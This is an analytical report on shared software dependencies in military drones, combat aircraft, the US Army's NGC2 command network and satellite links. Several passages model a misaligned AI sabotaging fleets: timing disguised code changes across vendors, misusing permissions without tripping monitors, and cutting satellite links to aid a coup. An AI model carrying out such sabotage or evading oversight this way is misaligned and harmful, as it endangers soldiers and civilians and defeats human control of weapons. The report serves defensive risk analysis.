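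Anduril uses the name Lattice for both the AI pilot that flew the Fury and the command software that sends tasks to vehicles. It has long presented Lattice as the common software for its surveillance towers, drones and underwater vehicles. The US Army is also building a command network with Lattice. The shared name doesn't prove that these products share code, and Anduril has not published how much they have in common.

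Auterion sells software and small flight computers to drone makers that don't want to develop their own. In 2025 it announced a Pentagon contract to send 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine, where they would go onto drones from various manufacturers. Because those drones would share Auterion's kits, counting manufacturers would overstate how varied the fleet is.

For the CCAs, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), a set of slides, assigns the aircraft's maker responsibility for flight autonomy and for fitting the AI pilot into the vehicle. Other parts are common to several suppliers:

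| Layer | Who provides it | What shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight autonomy | Each aircraft's maker | Aircraft of one type |
| Mission autonomy | Mainly one vendor, from 2027 | Potentially both types |
| Development kit and reference code | A consortium that includes the Air Force | All mission autonomy vendors |
| Command messages | A government-owned standard | Any aircraft, sensor or program that adopts it |
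| Ground control | A separate Air Force programme | Potentially all CCAs |

The third row comes from Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) describes the command standard, which defines common messages for coordinating vehicles, sensors and software.

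Sharing a written standard is less dangerous than sharing a program. If four companies implement the same message format, each writes its own code, so a programming mistake by one will not necessarily appear in the others' code. But a mistake in the standard would affect all four. For instance, if the format left out a field for the identity of the person giving an order, software that followed it exactly could not check that identity.

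Reference code is riskier because vendors can copy it straight into their products. It isn't public how much of the A-GRA code ends up in the aircraft. If the vendors use it only for laboratory tests, a flaw in it may never reach the aircraft.

### The monoculture argument and its critics

In September 2003, a few weeks after the Blaster worm had spread through Windows computers, seven security specialists warned about software monocultures in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered security because one flaw exposed nearly everyone. EDRi, a European digital rights group, quotes the report as saying that the reasons to avoid monoculture are "just as reasonable and obvious" in computing as in farming. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010), one of the seven, gave the example of the Irish potato famine, in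 which a single disease destroyed the genetically identical crop.

Whether the report's argument was right can't be judged from who published it or from Geer's firing. The trade association that published it included competitors of Microsoft. Geer's employer, the security company @stake, fired him over the report, saying that he had not obtained approval and that its views conflicted with the company's.

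Critics replied that variety is expensive and creates its own problems. The industry analyst Michael Gartenberg, quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, argued that a business with several operating systems takes on the flaws of all of them. Using several vendors would also add considerably to the testing of CCAs. If each vendor issued a monthly release and testers had to try it on both aircraft types, one vendor would require 24 rounds of testing a year and four would require 96. The F-35 programme's shortage of cyber testers suggests that the Pentagon may not have enough people for the extra work.

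Bradner (2004) accepted that using ten unrelated operating systems would put only about 10 per cent of an organisation's computers at risk from any one flaw, but thought this irrelevant because he doubted that anyone could find more than three for personal computers. This objection is weaker for CCAs, because the Air Force already has six vendors under contract and has flown software from three of them.

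*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) instead recommends running the same software everywhere but using a program to vary each copy automatically. For example, the computer can arrange each copy's memory differently, so an attack that depends on finding data at a certain address works on one machine but fails on another. The owner still has only one product to buy and maintain.

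This works well against an intruder who exploits a programming error from outside, but not against a malicious release, because every varied copy would still carry out its instructions. Birman and Schneider, in *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, treat "trust attacks" as a separate problem. A poisoned update and a false order from a genuine account both abuse trust in this way.

By 2010 Schneier had moved some distance towards the critics. He still considered monoculture dangerous but thought that protecting existing systems mattered more than diversifying them. He compared computer infrastructure to a bird, which raises a few offspring carefully, and contrasted it with a lobster, which produces many. A $30 million jet is clearly like the bird. Cheap attack drones are closer to the lobster's offspring, but only if they really differ from one another, and thousands of drones loaded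 with the same program lack that variety.

### The CrowdStrike fault of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. Early on 19 July 2024 it sent customers a routine update containing an accidental error that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the error affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed treatment.

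The update contained data about new threats but no new program code. CrowdStrike later explained that this type of data file had 21 fields, while the program reading it supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had caused no trouble because they never made the program check the 21st field. The July file did, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Falcon ran in the kernel, the most privileged part of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

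An automated check should have rejected the file, but the check had a bug. CrowdStrike then sent the file to everyone at once. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the program, but not new threat data. An air force could make the same mistake if it released its AI pilots in stages but sent new tactics or threat data to every aircraft on the same day.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but someone had to restart many of the crashed ones in a special mode and delete the file by hand. It took about ten days for 99 per cent of the affected computers to work again. If the same thing happened to 500 CCAs on the ground at the start of a war, the Air Force might lose most of the fleet for several days.

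The case also complicates the 2003 argument. The common cause was CrowdStrike's program, not Windows itself, and an airline and a hospital with little else in common both failed because they had bought the same security product. Variety did protect some machines, since computers running macOS or Linux were unaffected, but a company with four brands of Windows computer would have gained no protection from having different brands.

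### One stack or four

Suppose the Air Force has 500 CCAs, and an intruder has a 5 per cent chance of compromising any one autonomy stack during a year. If every aircraft runs the same stack, the chance of losing control of all 500 is 5 per cent. If four independent stacks each run on 125 aircraft, the chance that the intruder compromises at least one stack is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 per cent, but the chance of losing control of all 500 aircraft is 0.05⁴, or about 0.0006 per cent.

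The expected loss is 25 aircraft with either one stack (0.05 × 500) or four (4 × 0.05 × 125). Four stacks make small losses more common and total loss extremely rare.

A shared cause of failure weakens this protection, as it does for key holders. Suppose all four stacks use the same code library or cloud service, and an intruder has a 1 per cent chance of taking over every aircraft through it. The chance of losing the whole fleet is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05⁴, or just over 1 per cent.

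| Arrangement | Lose at least a quarter | Lose at least half | Lose all | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stack | 5% | 5% | 5% | 25 aircraft |
| Two stacks | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% | 25 |
| Four stacks | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% | 25 |
| One stack with the shared component | 5.95% | 5.95% | 5.95% | 30 |
| Four stacks with the shared component | 19.4% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 30 |

The shared library raises the chance that all four stacks fail together about 1,600-fold, to 1 per cent. Adding more stacks would leave it at 1 per cent, because they would all contain the library. Four stacks are still much safer than one, which has a 5.95 per cent chance of failure, but after the first few the Air Force should spend its money on securing or removing the shared library.

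Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two US central bank economists, reach the same conclusion in a more general setting in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model groups of AI agents built on one underlying model and prove that adding agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain floor. A bad update acts as a common shock in their analysis, much as it did at CrowdStrike. They also conclude that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible, but this follows partly from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. Monitoring is still of some use to an operator who can stop a CCA before it fires.

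Their analysis of deliberate attacks suggests that the 5 per cent in the table shouldn't be the same in every row. If compromising a stack takes the same effort whether it runs 125 aircraft or 500, the larger fleet is the better target, and intruders will try harder to compromise it. But an air force with one stack can spend its whole security budget on it. If that reduced the risk from 5 to 2 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 10 aircraft, well below the 25 for four ordinary stacks, though the chance of losing the whole fleet would still be 2 per cent.

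The safer arrangement depends on how many aircraft an intruder needs. An intruder who wants to start a war or destroy one headquarters might manage with 125, and four stacks give more than three times as many chances to do so. But defeating the rest of the armed forces takes most of the fleet, which four separate stacks make much harder to seize. The second case seems more relevant to a seizure of power, provided that the unaffected aircraft can fight back. If they are in hangars while the compromised aircraft are in the air, 125 may be enough.

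### Interchangeable software and actual variety

Geer and colleagues had asked Microsoft to publish some of its specifications, partly so that other companies' products could compete. The Air Force did something similar when it published A-GRA in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). Open interfaces have clearly helped competition, since they let Anduril's rejected software back into the contest and let Shield AI fly an Anduril-built aircraft.

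But competition among vendors doesn't guarantee that a fleet will run varied software. Under the older way of buying aircraft, General Atomics and Anduril would each have written the whole stack for their own jets, so the Air Force would have had two stacks. With A-GRA, one vendor can supply the mission autonomy software for both jets. If the "primary" provider's software flies every CCA, an architecture meant to prevent dependence on one company will have moved the fleet from the second row of the table to the first, at least for the AI pilot.

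Open Arsenal advertises the ability to send new behaviours "across the entire unmanned fleet simultaneously", which is almost exactly the reach that a seizure requires. A staged rollout would mean giving up simultaneous updates.

The Air Force could keep the variety that A-GRA makes possible by licensing two or three AI pilots, flying each on part of both fleets, and making sure that no squadron relies on only one. It already has the contracts to do this. However, its payment scheme ties the full licence fee to combat capability and feedback from operators, who can't tell from the cockpit whether a wingman's code contains a back door, even though they can tell whether it flies well.

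A second AI pilot would be valuable even if it were only kept in reserve. When the Bundeswehr lost trust in Quantum Systems' software, it had to ground the drones. An air force with a tested alternative could load it and resume flying within hours or days. Maintaining the alternative would still be expensive, because it would have to be kept up to date and crews would have to know how it behaves.

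The ability to exchange software also creates a new target. Suppose four stacks each fly a quarter of the fleet, and one central service can load any approved stack onto any aircraft. An intruder who controls that service and one stack can load the compromised stack onto all 500 aircraft. If the service and each stack have independent 5 per cent chances of being compromised, the probability of losing the whole fleet is about 0.05 × 0.185 (the chance that at least one stack is compromised), or 0.9 per cent, compared with 0.0006 per cent without the service. Requiring a technician at each base to confirm the change would remove most of this danger but slow recovery.

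A misaligned AI could itself be the common cause. If a vendor trains one AI pilot and copies it onto 500 aircraft, every copy has any unintended aim the original learned, even if no one breaks into the system. Four separately trained pilots would be less likely to share such an aim. But if all four companies use the same AI model to write and test their software, that model belongs in the table as a shared component, even though it doesn't run on the aircraft.

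Sabotage by a misaligned AI model would also be harder to find than a faulty library, because the model could write a different-looking change for each vendor. It could still have all the changes take effect on the same day. Rival companies don't normally share source code, so a reviewer at Shield AI who found something odd might never learn that a reviewer at Collins had found something similar. The Air Force is in the best position to compare such reports because it is a customer of all four vendors. It could also ask them which AI models they use and require some of them to use different ones.

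## The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control network

Drones that run different companies' software can still receive orders from one command network. The US Army is building such a network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), around Lattice, the Anduril software that sends tasks to vehicles. NGC2 replaces older systems that each handled one function, such as artillery, supply or airspace, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). Much like network-centric warfare in 1998, NGC2 is meant to help commanders decide faster by having everyone work from the same data.

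### Four layers and a fire mission

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The transport layer moves information between users over radios and satellite links. The infrastructure layer supplies computers and storage, the data layer gives all the applications a common source of information, and the application layer holds the tools that soldiers use. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in the 2026 fiscal year, of which $140 million (4 per cent) was for the data layer. That layer is a much more valuable target than its small share of the budget suggests, because one false entry there can show up in many applications.

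Most of the data layer consists of Lattice and Foundry, a program from the data company Palantir. By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Soldiers use the applications to plan, communicate by radio, conduct electronic warfare, fly drones and track units.

*Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes how a request for artillery fire travels through the network. A forward observer, a soldier who looks for targets, reports a target on a handheld device linked to the division's main system. Software there sorts the data and publishes it on the artillery's shared display and in the program that manages fire missions. A fire support officer then sends the mission to the guns, where a crew loads and fires.

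Soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, fired 26 live howitzer missions with the NGC2 prototype in September 2025. Anduril, which makes the prototype, reported that these soldiers fired within seconds while crews using the older system struggled with delays. Faster firing is the main reason the Army wants NGC2.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

Earlier that month, the Army's own security official had rated the prototype "very high risk". Gabriele Chiulli was then chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, and he was responsible for authorising the prototype. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, which carries a Reuters report, gives his main findings:

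- Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or job.
- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that someone still had to assess.

The 200 unassessed vulnerabilities in the third finding probably include many that nobody could exploit, because code scanners often flag such weaknesses. But an intruder would need only one that worked, and the other two findings meant that this intruder might then have reached everything without leaving a record. Chiulli therefore warned of an adversary with "persistent undetectable access".

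He also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system", Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The schedule was tight. The Army had signed an 11-month, $99.6 million prototype agreement with Anduril's team in July, and Anduril said it had a working prototype eight weeks later.

### The replies

The memo became public at the start of October, and Palantir's shares fell by more than 7 per cent that Friday. Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with them in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That could be true and still consistent with Chiulli's published criticisms, which concern users' permissions, missing logs and other companies' applications.

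Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025) reports a more specific answer from Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who said that Lattice already had the necessary security features and that the company had simply turned them on. If so, the repair was quick, but Luckey was also conceding that the first prototype ran without those features.

Leonel Garciga, then the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and reduce the risk. Pomerleau reported that the Army said it had mitigated several of the risks, but the Army has not published a list of the fixes or an independent test of them. Later in October, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described finer access control as something "we really want to achieve", according to GovCIO Media's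 *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and wanted officials to raise such concerns in conversation, because "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business". A conversation may well get a fault fixed sooner, but officials and Congress need a written list to check a year later whether every fault was fixed. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft of the annual defence act would withhold half of NGC2's development money until the Army secretary submitted a report on it.

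### Least privilege, logging and segmentation

Chiulli's first finding is that the network lacks least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its job requires. For example, a supply clerk could see how much fuel a tank company has but could not open the list of artillery targets. The simplest version ties permissions to a person's role. Rey wants a finer version, attribute-based access control, which also considers labels on the data and facts about the user, such as clearance and unit. Someone must first label the data correctly, which is a lot of work in an army.

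Logging means recording who did what and when, preferably where the people and programs being recorded cannot edit the log. A log can't stop a crew from firing a shell seconds after a false order, so it is most useful afterwards. If the Army finds a stolen account, it can use the log to check what that account touched and correct it. Without a log, it would have to distrust all the data the account could reach, which in this prototype was everything. The division would be in much the same position as the Bundeswehr when it grounded its drones, except that it would have lost trust in its whole command system.

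Segmentation divides a network so that getting into one part doesn't give access to the rest. The Army's old systems were separate from one another, which segmented them unintentionally. NGC2 is designed to remove that separation, but its designers can add new boundaries in software, for example between Army divisions or between artillery and supply.

Least privilege and segmentation work much better together than alone. The Army used more than 2,500 devices in a division exercise in May 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system*). Suppose each of 15 formations has 2,500 accounts, and an intruder has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of capturing each one. If every account in a formation has full access, the intruder's chance of capturing at least one full-access account there is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰, or 92 per cent. If only 20 accounts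 have full access, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or 2 per cent.

| Accounts with full access | Network | Chance that all 15 formations are exposed | Average number exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,500 per formation | Shared | Almost 100% | 15 |
| All 2,500 per formation | One segment per formation | 28% | 13.8 |
| 20 per formation | Shared | 26% | 3.9 |
| 20 per formation | One segment per formation | Practically zero | 0.3 |

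Dividing the network into segments does little by itself here, because an intruder with 2,500 chances in each formation will get into nearly all of them. The last row understates the risk to real networks, though, because a flaw in the data layer could expose all 15 formations regardless of their permissions.

Least privilege also conflicts with the purpose of NGC2. Rey complained that Army data is "siloed in all these different places", and he wants to gather it so that AI can work on it. A planning program with data on fuel, weather, enemy positions and ammunition will usually make better plans than one with data only on fuel. Commanders will therefore have a good reason to approve each request for wider access, and after enough approvals the program may have nearly the access that Chiulli objected to.

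### From two data layers to one

The Army tested two versions of NGC2 for most of a year. Anduril led the work with the 4th Infantry Division, while Lockheed Martin built a different data layer for the 25th. On 22 June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead work on a common data layer, as Pomerleau (2026) reports in *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. Palantir remains a partner, and another company, Raft, provides data catalogues and tools for converting data between formats.

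The two divisions can now share data and repairs more easily, but a flaw that would previously have affected only one of them can now affect both. Lockheed Martin still leads the rest of the work at the 25th, so the divisions' applications and hardware can differ.

The common baseline includes the tools for installing software on the network, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Whoever controls those tools may be more powerful than a general with an ordinary account, because they could change the programs the general uses to see the battle. The Army has not said how many people must approve a software release.

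At an exercise in the Mojave Desert in July, Army officials told invited reporters that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. They said monitoring software had recently detected one application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

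The quarantine is better evidence of progress than the companies' statements, because the odd behaviour could hardly have been detected on a network with no record of activity. But the power to quarantine programs also lets the monitoring software cut off service, so an intruder who made the artillery program look suspicious could get the Army to disable it.

Officials said less about what each user can access. Soldiers used to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing gloves in moving vehicles, and commanders had the vendors replace this with a single login backed by other checks. The change was sensible, since soldiers who can't log in under fire will find a way around the password. But if an enemy captures a tablet that is logged in, they may be able to use it until someone reports it missing.

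GAO reports that an Army evaluation of a test in early 2026 listed a review of system vulnerabilities as work for later events. In May, 11 cyber teams playing the enemy attacked the network during the Ivy Mass exercise, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*. The Army has not disclosed whether any team moved from one user's data to another's.

The exercise showed that people may be slow to recognise an attack. When the opposing force jammed radios only partially, soldiers assumed their equipment was faulty and tried to repair it. An intruder who delayed or corrupted a small part of the data might cause the same reaction. NGC2's developers are working on algorithms to show users whether a fault or jamming is the more likely cause.

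On 30 September, before public answers were available, Anduril won a five-year Army contract, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, for expanding the network. *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the first $162.8 million will extend the common data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific. GAO found that the Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032 but has no detailed schedule.

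Anduril says no single company should control every part of the Army's command system. In October, the Army announced $93.6 million in awards to nine companies that build applications for it (Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Buying from several companies protects the Army against dependence on one application maker, but gives less protection against a compromised data layer, which all nine companies' products would use.

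### What one account could see, alter and order

Suppose an intruder, or a misaligned AI running inside one application, controls a single ordinary account. The public evidence is clearest about what that account could see and weakest about what it could order:

| Power | Prototype of September 2025 | Design described in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| See | All data and applications | Only what its permissions allow, if the fixes work. The Army has not published the permissions |
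| Alter | Unclear. Chiulli warned that users could "misuse" data, and no log would have shown who did | Probably less, and monitoring may notice unusual changes |
| Order | Unclear. The account could open every application, but perhaps not send a fire mission | A fire support officer sends missions. Whether the software stops everyone else is not public |

Access to data is different from authority to fire. A user might be able to open the artillery program and read every mission but not be able to send one. A well-designed system checks the two permissions separately, and NGC2 may have done so even in September 2025. Chiulli's published findings don't establish whether it did, so they don't show that any soldier with a tablet could have fired the division's guns.

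An intruder using an account without authority to fire could still influence what others fire at. An observer's account, for example, is allowed to report targets, so an intruder could use it to report an enemy column where there is a village. The fire support officer might check the report against drone video or ask the observer by radio. The gun crew usually can't see the target and would have little reason to object. If the intruder could also alter the shared display, as someone with control of the data layer might, the officer's check could fail too.

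A fire support officer's account is more dangerous because gun crews expect orders from it. If an attacker used it to send a false order, only the crew could prevent the shot. They might refuse to fire towards their own headquarters, but they would probably accept a plausible target in enemy territory.

In July 2026 soldiers in the Mojave were using new drones that were not connected to NGC2, Lawrence notes, so no NGC2 account could have given those drones orders. The Army intends to connect many kinds of weapons. Armed drones have no gun crew, so once the Army connects them, the only barrier between a false order and an attack may be a permission check in software, and the same vendors supply the tools for changing that software. The Army has not said publicly whether a strike by such a drone would need a second person's approval, or whether the drone itself would check for that approval.

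Lattice is also spreading to other weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* that a Pentagon task force chose it to coordinate defences against small drones, and that at least 20 vendors connected their equipment to it in a September exercise. An account on one installation might not work on the other, but a flaw in code that both run could affect an army's own drones and its defences against hostile ones at the same time.

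In the September 2025 prototype, a misaligned AI would have needed almost no effort to gain access, the first of the four conditions for a seizure. A supply-planning program could have read the whole division's data, and nobody could have determined later what it had read. Least privilege would confine the same program to supply data. It could still do harm within its job, for instance by sending ammunition to the wrong brigade, but it would need another account or a deceived officer to aim a gun. Monitoring helps less, because an AI that misuses only the permissions it already has may never behave unusually enough to trigger a quarantine.

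Some soldiers at the July exercise kept maps on whiteboards, partly because they were still learning to use their tablets. This gave them a safeguard that the designers had not planned. A whiteboard is slow and soon out of date, but nobody can change it through the data layer, so an officer who sees a strange target on the tablet can check it against the whiteboard. Soldiers will probably stop keeping whiteboards as they get better with the tablets. In September, III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to replace an older network with NGC2 under the Army's new fielding process (Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*).

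## Viasat, Starlink and the failure of shared communications

A command network such as NGC2 needs radios and satellite links to carry its messages, and armed forces rent many of those links from companies. A satellite operator can stop carrying a customer's orders, but it usually can't aim the customer's weapons, because it can't read or forge orders that the customer has encrypted and signed. Between 2022 and 2026, armed forces lost satellite links because of an attack, software faults and decisions by the people who controlled the network.

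### Viasat on the morning of the invasion

As Russian forces invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, intruders gained control of management functions in KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the US company Viasat. They sent commands to a large number of household modems at once, leaving the modems unable to connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes the commands as "legitimate", meaning the modems accepted them as coming from the operator.

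The attack took 40,000 to 45,000 modems offline on a network with more than 100,000 customers, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. Most active modems in Ukraine stopped working, as did many elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, 5,800 wind turbines lost their remote connection. Their maker, Enercon, reported that they kept generating power automatically, but it could no longer monitor them remotely. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's security chief, later said the company had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service.

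In May 2022, US and European officials blamed Russia for the attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, which they believe was meant to stop Ukraine's government and military from communicating. Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* cites a Ukrainian official who spoke of a "huge loss in communications". It is unclear how much of that loss affected the army. The intruders reached only one consumer section of the network. Viasat says the government users it managed directly kept their service, although they used the same satellite, so segmenting the network seems to have protected them.

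Viasat stabilised the network within days but could not repair some modems over the air. It had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March, and thousands of the original modems never worked again. A drone fleet with disabled terminals would face the same problem, and technicians might have to deliver the replacements under fire.

### Kherson and Crimea in 2022

Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink, a satellite internet service from Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to steer drones, share video and direct artillery. In late September 2022, as they advanced in the Kherson region, Musk reportedly told an engineer to cut coverage there. ARISE News, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that staff deactivated at least 100 terminals. Surveillance drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to find targets, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed, though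 Ukraine later took the town. Musk had written "We would never do such a thing" a few months before the Reuters report appeared, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error.

A better-known episode that year involved a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet near Crimea. Pringle (2023) relayed an account by Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, that Musk refused to provide Starlink access for the operation. Isaacson wrote that the explosive-laden sea drones lost their connection and washed ashore. He later clarified that coverage was already off in Crimea and Musk had declined to extend it there, but the drones stopped in both versions.

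### A bad upgrade and two dozen boats

On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025) quotes SpaceX's Michael Nicolls, who blamed "key internal software services that operate the core network". The day after the outage, Reuters named Nicolls as the engineer who carried out Musk's order over Kherson. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, cites an industry report that traced the fault to a software upgrade on the ground computers that control the satellites. Gregory Falco, a space security specialist at Cornell University, had guessed that the cause was a bad update like CrowdStrike's but could not rule out a cyberattack (Daily Maverick, 2025).

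Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, reported that Starlink was down "across the entire front". Some crews flew combat missions without video and others postponed theirs, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025).

The next month, another global outage interrupted a US Navy test off California and left two dozen uncrewed boats bobbing in the water for almost an hour, as Reuters learned from internal Navy documents (Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026)). In tests that April, Starlink had trouble carrying enough data to control many boats and aircraft at once. In its report on those tests, the Navy also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

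### The list of approved terminals

Russian troops also used Starlink terminals, which they had obtained through intermediaries. Ukrainian News reported that by January 2026 they were mounting the terminals on attack drones with a range of up to 500 kilometres. At Kyiv's request, SpaceX began disconnecting every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a government list. Ukrainian soldiers could register theirs through DELTA, a military communications platform (Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces*). SpaceX also began cutting off terminals that moved above a speed that different reports put at between 70 and 90 kilometres an hour.

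After Starlink restricted Russian forces' use of its service in Ukraine, a Russian soldier said, "All we've got left now are radios, cables and pigeons," in a message that Ukrainian forces intercepted and Kyiv Post published. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry called the situation a disaster for Russia, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. The restrictions also disconnected some Ukrainian units that had not yet registered.

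In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023, according to a US research group cited in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?* (The Moscow Times, 2026). The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak considered the Starlink cut-off one of several causes. Russia had also weakened its own communications that month by slowing down Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers used to share coordinates and drone sightings. In *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) expected the two losses together to cause inefficiency, "but not the collapse of command systems".

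In October the speed limit affected Ukraine's military terminals, which had been exempt under special accounts. Many were on Starshield, the version of the service that SpaceX developed for the Pentagon. On the night of 13 October the terminals began losing their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour (Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026)). A Ukrainian regiment commander said missions failed and "we lost drones because communications were cut off" (Standard-Examiner's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (2026)). By 15 October the terminals worked again at up to 160 kilometres an hour.

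Three officials told Reuters that the order to limit Ukraine's Starshield service came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House described a "technical malfunction" and a senior official denied that President Trump had requested limits. Musk said that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield.

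The speed limit was a reasonable defence against Russian drones. But it also meant that Ukrainian drones needed an exemption to fly, so whoever controlled the exemptions could ground them without tampering with a satellite or a drone.

### Different causes, similar effects

| Event | Cause | What lost its connection | Effect on the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viasat, February 2022 | Attack | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | A reported "huge loss in communications" |
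| Kherson, September 2022 | Owner's decision, according to Reuters | At least 100 terminals | Drones lost contact and an encirclement failed |
| Starlink, July 2025 | Fault | Users worldwide | Crews flew without video or postponed missions |
| US Navy test, August 2025 | Outage, probably a fault | Two dozen boats | The test stopped for almost an hour |
| Russian units, February 2026 | Owner's decision, at Ukraine's request | Unregistered and fast-moving terminals | Drones lost live control and units lost touch |
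| Starshield, October 2026 | Disputed (an order or a malfunction) | Terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian drones | Missions failed and drones were lost |

A drone crew whose screen goes blank usually can't tell which of the causes in the table is responsible, but the cause affects how service can be restored. SpaceX engineers wanted to end the July outage and did so within hours. When service is cut off deliberately, customers have to persuade or replace whoever made the decision.

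A network's owner can also restrict service more selectively than a fault would. SpaceX can limit Starlink by location, account and the speed at which a terminal is moving. A limit of 72 kilometres an hour hardly affects a ground robot, but it can stop a drone that has to fly fast to intercept another aircraft.

### What a vehicle does without its link

An uncrewed vehicle typically expects a regular signal from its controller. If none arrives for a set number of seconds, its software starts a preset response. The best response depends on the vehicle and its mission.

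A boat can stop and float for hours, though the current will move it. A small hovering drone would drain its battery within minutes, and a winged aircraft has to keep circling to stay up. Many commercial drones fly back to where they took off, which saves the aircraft but can lead an enemy to the crew.

Cutting a link doesn't stop other weapons, such as Russia's Shahed drones, which fly to coordinates entered before launch. A drone that an operator steers live can follow a moving truck, but without its link it may miss or crash. Sea drones also need the connection, because operators use it to guide them and to identify targets on video, as Sidharth Kaushal explains in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

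The way drones respond to losing contact gives the network's operator a little more power than it seems to have, though the operator still can't choose new targets. If every drone in a fleet returns home when it loses contact, switching off the network has the same effect as ordering a general retreat. If every drone continues its mission, switching off the network prevents commanders from calling back an attack they have already ordered.

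### Cutting off service without retasking

A misaligned AI that could only cut off communications would need an ally, or a force already in the field, to exploit the outage, as would one that withheld F-35 software. Suppose plotters command 500 of an army's 5,000 drones and loyal units command the other 4,500. If the AI disconnects the loyal drones and 90 per cent of them can't fight without a link, only 450 remain useful, slightly fewer than the plotters have. Signatures on orders would not prevent this, because no drone receives a false order.

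The advantage would shrink as the other side adapted. Russian units replaced some of their lost connections with cables and Wi-Fi relays. Stupak estimated that Russia would need about three months to find a solution it could use widely, which is a short time in a long war but far longer than a coup would need.

An AI working for a satellite operator might meet the conditions for such a cut-off fairly easily. If it prepared upgrades for the ground computers, its job would give it the access it needed, and the July 2025 fault shows how widely one upgrade can disrupt service. The cut-off could look like an accident for some hours. However, people would notice almost immediately that something was wrong, so the AI would have less time to prepare than if it quietly altered data.

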